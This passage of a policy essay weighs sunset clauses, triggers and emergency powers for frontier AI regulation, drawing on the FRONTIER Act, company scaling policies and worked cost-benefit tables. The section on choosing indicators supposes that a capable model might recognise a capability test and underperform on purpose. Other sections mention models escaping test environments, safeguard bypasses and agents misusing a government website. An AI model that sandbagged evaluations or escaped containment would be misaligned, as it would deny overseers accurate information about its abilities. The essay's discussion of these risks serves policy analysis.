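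The agency set new limits on fine particles in 1997, relying heavily on two large studies that linked the particles to early deaths. Industry disputed the studies. While the agency was still preparing to enforce the limits, independent researchers reanalysed the original data and largely confirmed the results. Congress also paid for more research. When the agency next revised the limits, in 2006, it had far stronger evidence.

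It was also four years late. The agency has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and has finished some reviews only after outside groups sued. Still, unlike section 610 reviews, this one has outside scientists advising on it and research that starts years before the decision. An AI statute could copy both features, but a nine-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI.

### Making expiry the default

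On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless it assessed them on time and, where section 610 applied, reviewed them. The deadline was generally ten years after a regulation was issued or, for older regulations, five years after the new rule took effect. The department had concluded that agencies would review their rules only if failing to do so had consequences, and it cited its own finding that 85 percent of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited.

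Santa Clara County in California and several advocacy groups sued. The Biden administration postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, before it took effect. The department now said it had underestimated the work of assessing thousands of regulations, and that letting them expire could harm people who relied on them.

Nothing ever expired under the rule, so the episode provides no figure for g. The withdrawal does show that wrongful expiry can happen because officials run out of time, whatever the regulation's merits. A sunset clause in a single AI rule would not create a backlog of that size, but a small new office with three sets of regulations to write could still fall behind.

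President Trump returned to the idea in April 2025 with an executive order on energy regulation, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*. The order required agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to add "conditional sunset" dates to rules under listed statutes by 30 September 2025. Existing rules would expire one year after the sunset amendment took effect, and new ones after no more than five years. An agency could extend a rule any number of times, by up to five years each time, after inviting comment on the rule's costs and benefits.

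An agency that met the September deadline would have had about a year to decide on every existing rule the order covered. Under *State Farm*, an agency must also give reasons for rescinding a rule, and a court might not accept the arrival of the order's sunset date as a reason.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen defends expiring statutes as a way to act in stages against a new and poorly understood risk. He also points out that when a law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it.

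The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar is more sceptical, arguing that expiry dates in the tax code bring lobbyists back to Congress on a schedule and give legislators repeated chances to raise money from them. A frontier AI statute would affect some of the richest companies in the world, and if it had a sunset clause, they would know exactly when to spend money on lobbying and political donations.

Congress has made, or at least come close to making, both kinds of mistake that the formula describes. In 2001 it set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a law will lapse.

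In the opposite case, which is closer to frontier AI, a program lapses despite broad support in the House. Since 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against attack. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly, and the authority lapsed three days after the House vote. The government could no longer enforce the standards or screen plant workers for terrorist ties. More than a year later, Congress had not restored the program.

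Almost nobody in the House thought the danger had gone away. A rule against a rare disaster is especially likely to lapse this way, because in a normal year there are no victims to demand its renewal. One case can't establish how often this happens, but anyone who assumes that g is safely below 26 percent for a statute that Congress must renew ought to explain why an AI rule would fare better than the one for chemical plants.

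The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats, had similar trouble. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily that November. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency helped to hold up a long-term renewal. Disputes over the agency contributed at least as much to the delay as questions about whether the law worked.

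Companies also behave differently when they expect a law to expire. American developers installed about 13 gigawatts of wind power in 2012, as they hurried to qualify for a tax credit that was due to end, and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. An AI developer that expected a safety rule to lapse might hire contractors for two years instead of building a permanent security team. Using contractors would reduce the money lost if the rule ended, which makes the sunset clause look better in the formula, but it would probably also make the rule less effective while it lasted.

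Renewal also takes time, because extending a rule's expiry date normally means amending the rule through the usual procedure. If that took the 401 days that Cato found for the median large rule, an agency with a two-year sunset clause would have to start about eleven months after the rule took effect, with less than a year of evidence to defend it. Congress could ease this problem by writing a longer term or a quicker renewal procedure into the statute.

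The agency can set different defaults for different parts of a rule. Lists of required tests, which become outdated quickly, could expire after two years. It is safer for lasting duties, such as securing model weights or reporting incidents, to continue by default, with a review.

### What a rule must record from the start

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and large ammunition magazines for ten years and told the Attorney General to study the effects. The law exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned, including millions of magazines. When the criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, the exempted stock was still so large that he thought it was too early to judge the full effect. Congress let the ban expire that September. The ten-year term it had chosen was too short for an evaluation to settle much.

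A review of a frontier AI rule would face an even harder problem, because a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence. Officials would need to count events that might lead to one, such as models escaping a test environment or attempts to steal weights. They would also need to know about attempts that safeguards blocked, which are the best available evidence that the safeguards have any effect.

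Raw incident counts would mislead reviewers. Agents ran far more often in 2026 than in 2024, so incidents could multiply even if each hour of use became safer. New reporting duties also produce more reports. Developers would therefore have to record how much they used their models, starting before the safety duties took effect, so that the review had a baseline. Repeating some of the same tests on successive models would help separate changes in the models from changes in the tests.

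The review also needs cost data broken down by duty and date. In the example, the agency's decision depends on the $3 billion in compliance spending still to come, which the agency could not work out from a single total.

Agencies rarely plan how they will review a rule's effects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center looked at 22 large rules proposed in 2014 and found that none included such a plan. If planned data collection raised the accuracy of the two-year review in the example from 80 to 90 percent, the rule's value would rise by $860 million.

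The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would supply some of the evidence. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Verification organisations would assess the largest developers at least every six months. GAO would report each year on whether there were enough of these organisations and whether they were independent of the industry.

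The bill leaves gaps in the information that later reviewers would most need. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, but not attempts that safeguards stopped. The bill also doesn't require developers to report how much they use their models or what compliance costs them. The Under Secretary could fill part of this gap, because the bill lets her ask for additional information in incident reports. From January 2028, the incident information she publishes would be no more detailed than the anonymised, aggregated data required in her yearly report to Congress, so outsiders could not compare developers.

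The bill's timetable would also limit the evidence available to a review after two years. Suppose the Under Secretary licensed the first verification organisation on day 180, the deadline for the licensing rules. The largest developers would have another year to retain one, and the first assessment could arrive six months after that, at about day 727. Reviewers on day 730 might have one assessment of each developer, and if the first licence came late they would have none.

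### Expiry and review in AI bills and state laws

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its preemption of state laws after three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists no expiry for the draft's federal transparency and audit duties. This casts doubt on the reading that those duties would also have ended after three years, although a summary can leave out a clause.

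Which provision expires determines what happens if Congress does nothing. Protection is lost if a safety duty expires, but if preemption expires and the federal duties stay, the states regain their powers, and companies that prefer a single national standard must ask Congress for a renewal. If preemption expired when it should have been renewed, the result would be conflicting state requirements, which are expensive but reversible.

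The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) says the sponsor included the clause to force Congress to stay engaged as case law and technology change. The chemical plant standards show that a deadline can't force Congress to act and can only change what happens if it doesn't. Under the June draft, that result would have been tolerable.

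Supporters of preemption have also used the language of real options to defend time limits. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026) argues that a time limit avoids "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome" before people fully understand the technology. That is true when the alternative is a permanent ban on state laws. But a temporary ban without new federal duties is still a decision to wait, and it carries the cost of delay. The letter argues that existing laws and agencies would continue to apply, which is the same argument Rinehart makes and needs the same evidence.

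Three years is also a long time in this field. At four months per doubling, METR's time horizon would double nine times before the clause expired. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia was criticising what the article describes as a three-year provision in the FRONTIER Act, but the July text of the bill has no such provision, so he may have had the June draft in mind.

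The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's sunset clause, so neither its preemption nor its federal duties expire. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this would tie the states' hands permanently. "Permanently" is a little strong, since a later Congress could amend the law, but the states would need a new majority in both chambers to regain what the June draft would have returned to them automatically.

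That may change in Trahan's reworked bill, which would spare stricter state laws. A sunset clause on preemption would then matter much less, because states could respond to a new danger at any time. She released a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it was unclear whether the revision restored an expiry date.

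The July text relies instead on reviews by the Under Secretary. After her yearly review of the framework requirements, she doesn't have to publish her findings or explain a decision to change nothing. GAO's findings on compulsory reviews suggest how that could turn out. Every two years she must also review the thresholds and publish a decision with reasons, but she can't lower them, so this review can only release developers from the rules.

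The bill makes expiry the default only for emergency orders that suspend or restrict a particular model. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The Secretary alone can renew it, without a vote or a comment period, as many times as the facts support. An order that is still needed is therefore much less likely to lapse than it would be if renewal depended on Congress. The 90-day limit also means that a developer whose model proves safe does not have to wait years for relief.

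California's frontier AI statute has no general expiry date. Instead, from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Unlike the federal Under Secretary, the department can recommend wider as well as narrower coverage, but only the legislature can make the change. New York's law, which takes effect the same month, creates an office within the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports on large developers. If a federal statute leaves these laws in place, Congress could read several years of findings from both states before its own first review.

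## Triggers and standby powers

A sunset clause fixes the date of the agency's next decision, but nobody knows when the risk from frontier AI will become clear. Congress or an agency may therefore prefer to tie the decision to an event. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that brings an obligation into force when it is met. A rule could require outside testing before release, but only once models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A standby power is legal authority that Congress grants now for use only if a stated danger appears.

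Officials who write a trigger decide beforehand what will happen, and the obligation applies even if their successors would rather avoid the fight. A standby power can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but it is easier to neglect because someone has to choose to use it.

### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has an indicator, someone who measures it, a threshold, an obligation, and a lag before the obligation binds. In the FRONTIER Act, one such obligation is to publish a safety framework. For a company that has started training a frontier model, the indicator is its finances, which the company measures itself each month. The threshold is the bill's minimum for a large developer, and the lag is 90 days once the statute is a year old.

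Accountants can check a company's spending, so companies would find this indicator hard to dispute. But the agency can infer little from spending about what a company's models can do, and indicators more directly related to the danger are usually harder to measure.

The lag affects where the threshold should go. Suppose, with invented figures, that an obligation must bind before models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled work, and that the horizon doubles every four months. The threshold should then be

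160 hours ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 4)

With a two-month lag, the threshold is about 113 hours. With a one-year lag, it is 20 hours. If testers measured models only every three months, they might not notice the crossing for another three months, and the 20-hour threshold would have to fall to about 12 hours. METR's tests in mid-2026 gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so they could have supported only the 12-hour threshold.

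An agency that adopts a trigger has already written its rule, so the lag can be much shorter than the time a new rule takes. Suppose the agency in the invented example learns after two years that the risk is high, and then needs 401 days to write a rule, the Cato median. A trigger that takes 60 days would bring the rule into force 341 days sooner. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year, the chance over those 341 days is about 2.9 percent. On the earlier assumptions, the trigger would save about $2.9 billion of expected harm, or $0.5 billion if the yearly chance stayed at 0.5 percent. It would save less if the agency had already drafted its rule and taken comments during the two years.

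### Choosing an indicator

Capability tests can set off a trigger before anyone gets hurt. But they can miss an ability that testers didn't look for, or one that appears only after someone connects the model to new tools. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could put little effort into testing. A capable enough model might recognise the test and underperform.

Incidents come later, but legislators find them easier to understand. On 24 August, Alexandra Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had responded to the Hugging Face attack by calling for new containment language and a September committee vote on the bill. The attack worked as an informal trigger, but no rule fixed what had to follow or how soon. In September, the bill's sponsor was still hoping for a November hearing.

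The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make the process more formal. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would require that officials be told about incidents but leave them to decide how to respond.

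A reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help if developers don't look for incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. The article appeared in October. If a report could also trigger expensive duties, developers would have a reason to search less and to define incidents narrowly. An agency could weaken that incentive by applying the duties to every large developer, so that a developer wouldn't fall behind its competitors by reporting.

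The share of AI research done by AI could give the earliest warning, because it affects how fast later models will improve. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. An agency that checked once a year could have missed almost all of the rise. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a company could change the result by redefining what it means to lead a project. A high share does not show that the resulting models are dangerous.

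The government has no regular access to this figure. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (David DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose AI's role in building new models. Moran's bill would require reporting of evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself.

| Indicator | When it fires | How an agency could miss it | How a developer could game it |
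|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | Earliest, before the stronger models exist | Infrequent checks | Redefine what counts as AI-led work |
| Measured capability | Before harm, if tests cover the right ability | Tests too easy or too narrow | Test with little effort |
| Incidents without catastrophe | After a failure | Late discovery | Search less, define incidents narrowly |
| Catastrophe | Too late for the first one | Hard to miss | Dispute the cause |

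An agency can combine indicators. In the invented example, let h be the probability that the trigger fires if the risk is high, and a the probability that it fires if the risk is low. Before any deduction for harm during the wait, the conditional rule is worth, in billions of dollars,

5.6h − 3.6a

Suppose each of two independent indicators has an h of 60 percent and an a of 10 percent. A trigger using only one would be worth $3 billion. If the rule took effect when either indicator fired, the trigger would be worth about $4 billion, and if both had to fire, about $2 billion. Requiring only one of the two to fire causes more false alarms, but in this example their cost is smaller than the benefits that would otherwise be missed. Real indicators would rarely be independent, since one developer might supply the data for both, and adding a second indicator would then gain less.

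### Triggers that require harm

Legislators often regulate after a disaster, and this can work well when the harm would otherwise recur. In 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in the United States. The next year Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, which protected later patients.

A rule that begins after a catastrophe can't prevent it. If the catastrophe can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control, the rule has nothing left to prevent, and companies in the invented example would pay $6 billion for no benefit.

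Near misses are more useful. Suppose each serious incident has a chance c of becoming a catastrophe, the trigger fires at the first serious incident, and n more incidents occur before the obligation binds. If the incidents are independent, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the obligation is

1 − (1 − c)^(n + 1)

| Chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe | No further incidents during the lag | Three | Six |
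|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger works when near misses greatly outnumber catastrophes and the lag is short. In the bottom row, no near miss precedes the catastrophe, so the trigger always fires too late.

The near miss also has to resemble the catastrophe the rule is meant to prevent. An agency that watched hacking incidents would learn little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The break-ins of July 2026 could reasonably trigger duties on containment and security, but they would be a poor basis for triggering biological safeguards.

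### What company thresholds show

AI companies have written triggers for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets capability levels and the steps OpenAI must take when a model reaches them. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

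On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began the wider rollout with a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

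When OpenAI's trigger fired, the company delayed work and restricted sales. That counts against the view that a company will never admit to crossing its own threshold. But OpenAI chose the threshold, measured the model and judged its own safeguards. In August, Axios reported that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. There may have been good reasons for new rules, but a commitment is weaker than it seems if the company can amend it as its model approaches the threshold. OpenAI could still sell Astra, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have obeyed a trigger that required it to withhold the model entirely.

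Anthropic had made a more demanding commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

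The change fits a familiar pattern in which a promise to stop becomes harder to keep once competitors are close behind and the next model might cross the threshold. Anthropic did stop outside cyber evaluations that August and pause its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company may therefore still make limited pauses without a pledge, but Anthropic's earlier promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did lasted less than two and a half years.

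A legal trigger would bind Anthropic's American competitors at the same time, which would remove much of the company's reason for dropping its pledge. It would not bind Chinese developers training models in China. A developer can't amend a law by publishing a new version, and the government can fine a developer that violates it.

Governments also abandon commitments. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems a few days before they were due to apply. Triggers that depend on politicians are especially weak. A 2003 law requires the president to propose legislation when Medicare's trustees issue a formal funding warning. President Bush sent a proposal in 2008, but the House suspended the special procedure for considering it, and the Obama administration sent none despite further warnings. A trigger for frontier AI would be more dependable if it put the duty directly on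 developers and needed no further vote.

### Adopting a conditional obligation in advance

An agency can write such a trigger through ordinary notice and comment if a statute gives it authority over the subject. It publishes the indicator, threshold, obligation and lag together, takes comments on all of them, and issues a final rule. When the condition occurs, the obligation binds without a second rulemaking. If the agency left the threshold blank, or promised to decide on the obligation later, it would have to go through notice and comment again.

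The Clean Air Act already uses this method. State plans for areas with polluted air must include extra measures that take effect "without further action" if an area misses its deadline.

The Department of Transportation built a trigger into its seat belt rule after it lost *State Farm*. In 1984 it ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic belts, but promised to withdraw the order if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers funded a campaign for such laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met the federal criteria, so the requirement stayed. The carmakers' attempt to influence the indicator did some good because seat belt laws save lives, whereas a developer that influenced an AI indicator by testing less would provide no such benefit.

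The agency would have to justify the obligation when it adopted the rule, using evidence about models that might not exist yet. A court would be more likely to accept its reasons if the threshold described a danger the agency could already explain, such as the ability to break into a well-defended power grid. If the rule no longer made sense by the time the threshold was met, developers could petition to amend it. The agency could also give them a short period to contest the measurement, but not the merits of the obligation.

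Citing an outside test can make a rule outdated. Under federal publication rules, an agency that makes an outside document part of a regulation adopts only a particular edition. A rule that cited METR's January 2026 test suite would have relied on a suite that was too easy for the best models by May. The agency could instead describe the dangerous ability in words and name the office that decides whether a model has it. That rule would last longer but give officials more discretion and developers more to dispute.

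In its regulatory analysis under Circular A-4, the agency would multiply the cost of the obligation by the chance that it takes effect. If the trigger was right 80 percent of the time, like the earlier signal, it would have a 44 percent chance of firing, and the expected cost would be $2.64 billion instead of $6 billion. The agency should add what companies would spend preparing for a trigger that might never fire.

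The FRONTIER Act might allow a limited trigger. It requires developers to identify their risk thresholds in their frameworks. The Under Secretary could try to use her minimum requirements to specify some of those thresholds and the safeguards that should follow. But Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow, and a developer could argue in court that the bill leaves the choice of thresholds to the company.

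### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would give the Secretary of Commerce a standby power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need her agreement. An independent verification organisation that finds such a risk at one of the largest developers must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to issue an order in response.

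The power applies before release, which matters because companies use their most capable models internally first. An order would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model's weights could keep using them.

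The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and bears the burden of showing adequate evidence.

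A final order lasts 90 days. The order and any renewal each require a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger has passed. Congress receives a copy within three days. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violates an order can go to prison for up to 10 years.

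Only the federal district court in Washington can review a final order and set it aside as arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Courts can't review a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill limits this tactic by barring a second provisional order on materially the same facts.

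The central finding, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, is less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the definition can be met even if the disaster itself is not near, and it sets no minimum probability. A court might read it more strictly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add very little.

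Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and supports the bill, reads it strictly. It wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The literal reading would partly meet that concern but also let a Secretary suspend an AI model on thin evidence. Congress could avoid choosing between the two readings by keeping suspension for imminent disasters and adding a milder power to order companies to fix known faults.

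The bill also doesn't guarantee a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding. The Secretary must prepare one only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a department that never published any could skip the assessment.

Executive Order 12866 covers rules of general application, so an emergency order against one developer would not need a regulatory analysis under Circular A-4. No one would have to compare the cost of stopping the model today with the value of waiting a month for better tests. A Secretary who wanted to make that comparison could first use the provisional order, which stops the model while officials investigate.

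### The export directive of June 2026

The government has already used an existing power in much the same way. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a restricted related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check every user's citizenship immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

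Commerce issued the order under export control law. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* describes it as the first direct use of export controls on an AI model. The Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but nobody had enforced it.

The two sides disagree about what happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and it says the demonstration it reviewed exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted tester had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's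 request to fix or remove the model.

IBTimes UK reports that the warning came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider. A company with a commercial interest in a model can still be right about its dangers, but an agency should check the evidence itself before the company's report triggers an obligation.

Under section 8, the Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the suspension, and offer a hearing. The Secretary could also have restricted only certain uses. The bill makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could avoid its safeguards by giving a lesser reason. A directive that cited an ordinary national security concern might still be lawful under export control law, with no hearing and almost no court review. The developer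 would then have less protection when the alleged danger was smaller.

### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose "radical optionality", in which the government prepares to regulate AI without yet imposing substantive controls. In an article summarising the proposal, Bullock (2026) wants governments to avoid over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate very advanced systems competently if they arrive.

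Winter and Bullock's longer essay in *Radical Optionality* rests on three assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within about fifteen years, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The second is that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. The third is that nobody knows how or when it will arrive or how best to govern it. A reader who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits would have less reason to put off controls, and Bullock concedes that the proposal doesn't go far enough for such a reader.

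The measures they want now are mostly about information and people. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a federal agency. Employees could report dangers without fear of retaliation, even when nobody had broken a law. Governments would test models before release, share findings with allies, set voluntary security standards, and hire more experts than they currently need. One idea is a reserve corps of private-sector specialists the government could call on in an emergency.

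They also want agencies, not statutes, to define which models a law covers. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model that had reportedly cost less than $6 million, although that figure probably leaves out much of the research behind it. The FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness, since the Under Secretary can't lower its thresholds.

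Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They think that even a small improvement in such an important transition would justify this, and that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would still be worth taking. That goes too far as a general rule. The value of a 5 percent chance of success depends on how much the measure would achieve, and some measures would achieve more per dollar than others, so an agency following Circular A-4 would still have to compare them.

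The invented example gives a more modest version of the argument. Before any harm, waiting is worth $5.6 billion multiplied by the chance that the agency can still act when it learns the risk is high. Staff, information and legal authority that raised this chance from 50 to 80 percent would be worth about $1.7 billion, far more than a small office costs.

Rinehart also wants government to keep its options open, but he thinks existing law already gives regulators much of the power they need, whereas Winter and Bullock think governments have to create it. The June directive gives Rinehart some support, since Commerce took a model off the market within hours under a law Congress had passed long before. However, the order restricted foreign nationals' access, so Americans could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to check its users' citizenship. The order also did not stop the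 company from developing a stronger model.

The Trump administration has taken up part of each approach. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a task force on AI and has said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. They would use existing powers, which mostly apply after the fact. But one of the task force's committees is to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. MeriTalk reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days to make its recommendations.

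### Powers that go unused, get misused or become permanent

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that regulators given new powers will imagine problems to use them on. They answer that their measures aren't major powers that are easy to abuse, and that elected officials should oversee the agencies. Bullock admits in his article that he can't promise nobody will abuse new authority. But he expects AI companies to benefit too, because otherwise the government would be unprepared if the public suddenly demanded regulation.

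Their answer works because the list contains no power to stop a dangerous model. If Congress adopted only the listed measures, a well-informed agency might see a disaster coming and still need a new statute to prevent it, and the essay itself points out how hard federal legislation is to pass. Adding a power like section 8 would solve that problem but bring the objection back. Some people in business think that tradeoff is worthwhile. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

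Officials may also fail to use a power they have. In 2016 the Federal Reserve set out how it would make the largest banks hold extra capital when financial risks were building up. By the end of 2025 it had never raised this requirement above zero. That may have been the right judgment each time, but officials have an incentive not to act, because people can see what the requirement costs banks but not the crisis it prevents. A Secretary of Commerce deciding whether to stop a leading company's model would face the same incentive. Requiring the Secretary to answer every referral from a verifier in writing, with reasons, would make it harder to do nothing.

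The opposite danger is misuse, because the Secretary serves at the president's pleasure and a president could threaten a 45-day suspension to punish a company that had opposed him. Hearings and court review make this harder, but a developer could still lose customers in the meantime and not be fully compensated. The government published no technical evidence for the June directive, so outsiders can't judge whether it was justified or an overreaction.

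An emergency power can also turn into ordinary regulation. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run in an emergency, in many cases for up to 90 days, and renew the orders. In May 2025, the Department of Energy used this power to keep a Michigan coal plant open days before its planned closure, and it renewed the order that August and November. The department's *Learn more about Emergency Response*, a list of press releases, includes emergency orders from the summer of 2026 for hot weather in the Carolinas alongside others that kept coal plants open in Colorado and Indiana. The department says the grid needs these plants. Even if it is right, keeping plants open month after month through emergency orders amounts to making energy policy without notice and comment.

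Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's final orders temporary by limiting the number of renewals, for example to four. The original order and four renewals would last 450 days in total, slightly longer than the Cato median for writing a large rule. If the danger persisted, the agency could then replace the order with a regulation that had gone through public comment and OIRA review. But Congress would first have to give the Under Secretary broader rulemaking authority than the July text does.

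## Four timing options compared in one analysis

If Congress gave her that authority, the Under Secretary could issue a permanent rule, wait two years, issue a rule with a review after two years, or adopt a rule that binds only when a trigger is met. An agency that treats deferral as an alternative under Circular A-4 has to compare it with the other alternatives on the same terms, so all four belong in one table. The figures below are again invented.

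### The table and its crossover points

Three of the options have the same values as before. With a cost of $6 billion and a 0.4 probability of $20 billion in benefits, a permanent rule is worth $2.0 billion, and a rule with a perfect two-year review is worth $3.8 billion. Waiting is worth $5.6 billion minus x, the cost of delay.

Suppose that companies and testers spend $0.5 billion keeping the trigger rule ready, mostly on measuring the indicator and preparing to comply. The rule binds only if the risk is high. Because it starts partway through the two years, it averts 60 percent of the harm that a rule in force from the first day would avert. To reach 60 percent, the obligation would have to bind after about ten months if the danger is constant, or after almost 14 months if the danger doubles every year, because more of the harm would then come late.

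On the earlier assumptions, x is $100 billion × q, where q is the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe during the two years if the risk is high. The trigger rule is then worth, in billions of dollars,

5.6 − 0.5 − 0.4x = 5.1 − 0.4x

| Option | q = 0.5% | q = 2% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Wait two years | $5.1bn | $3.6bn | $0.6bn |
| Rule with a two-year review | $3.8bn | $3.8bn | $3.8bn |
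| Trigger rule | $4.9bn | $4.3bn | $3.1bn |

Waiting is best if q is below about 0.8 percent. The trigger rule is best from there up to about 3.25 percent, and the reviewed rule above that. The overall chance of a catastrophe in the two years is about one in 300 at the lower threshold and one in 77 at the upper one.

Rinehart recommends something like the waiting option for AI bills. The trigger rule is closer to what Winter and Bullock want, but it commits the agency to a particular obligation, which they would leave for later.

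The permanent rule is never best in this table, but only because the review is perfect and costs nothing.

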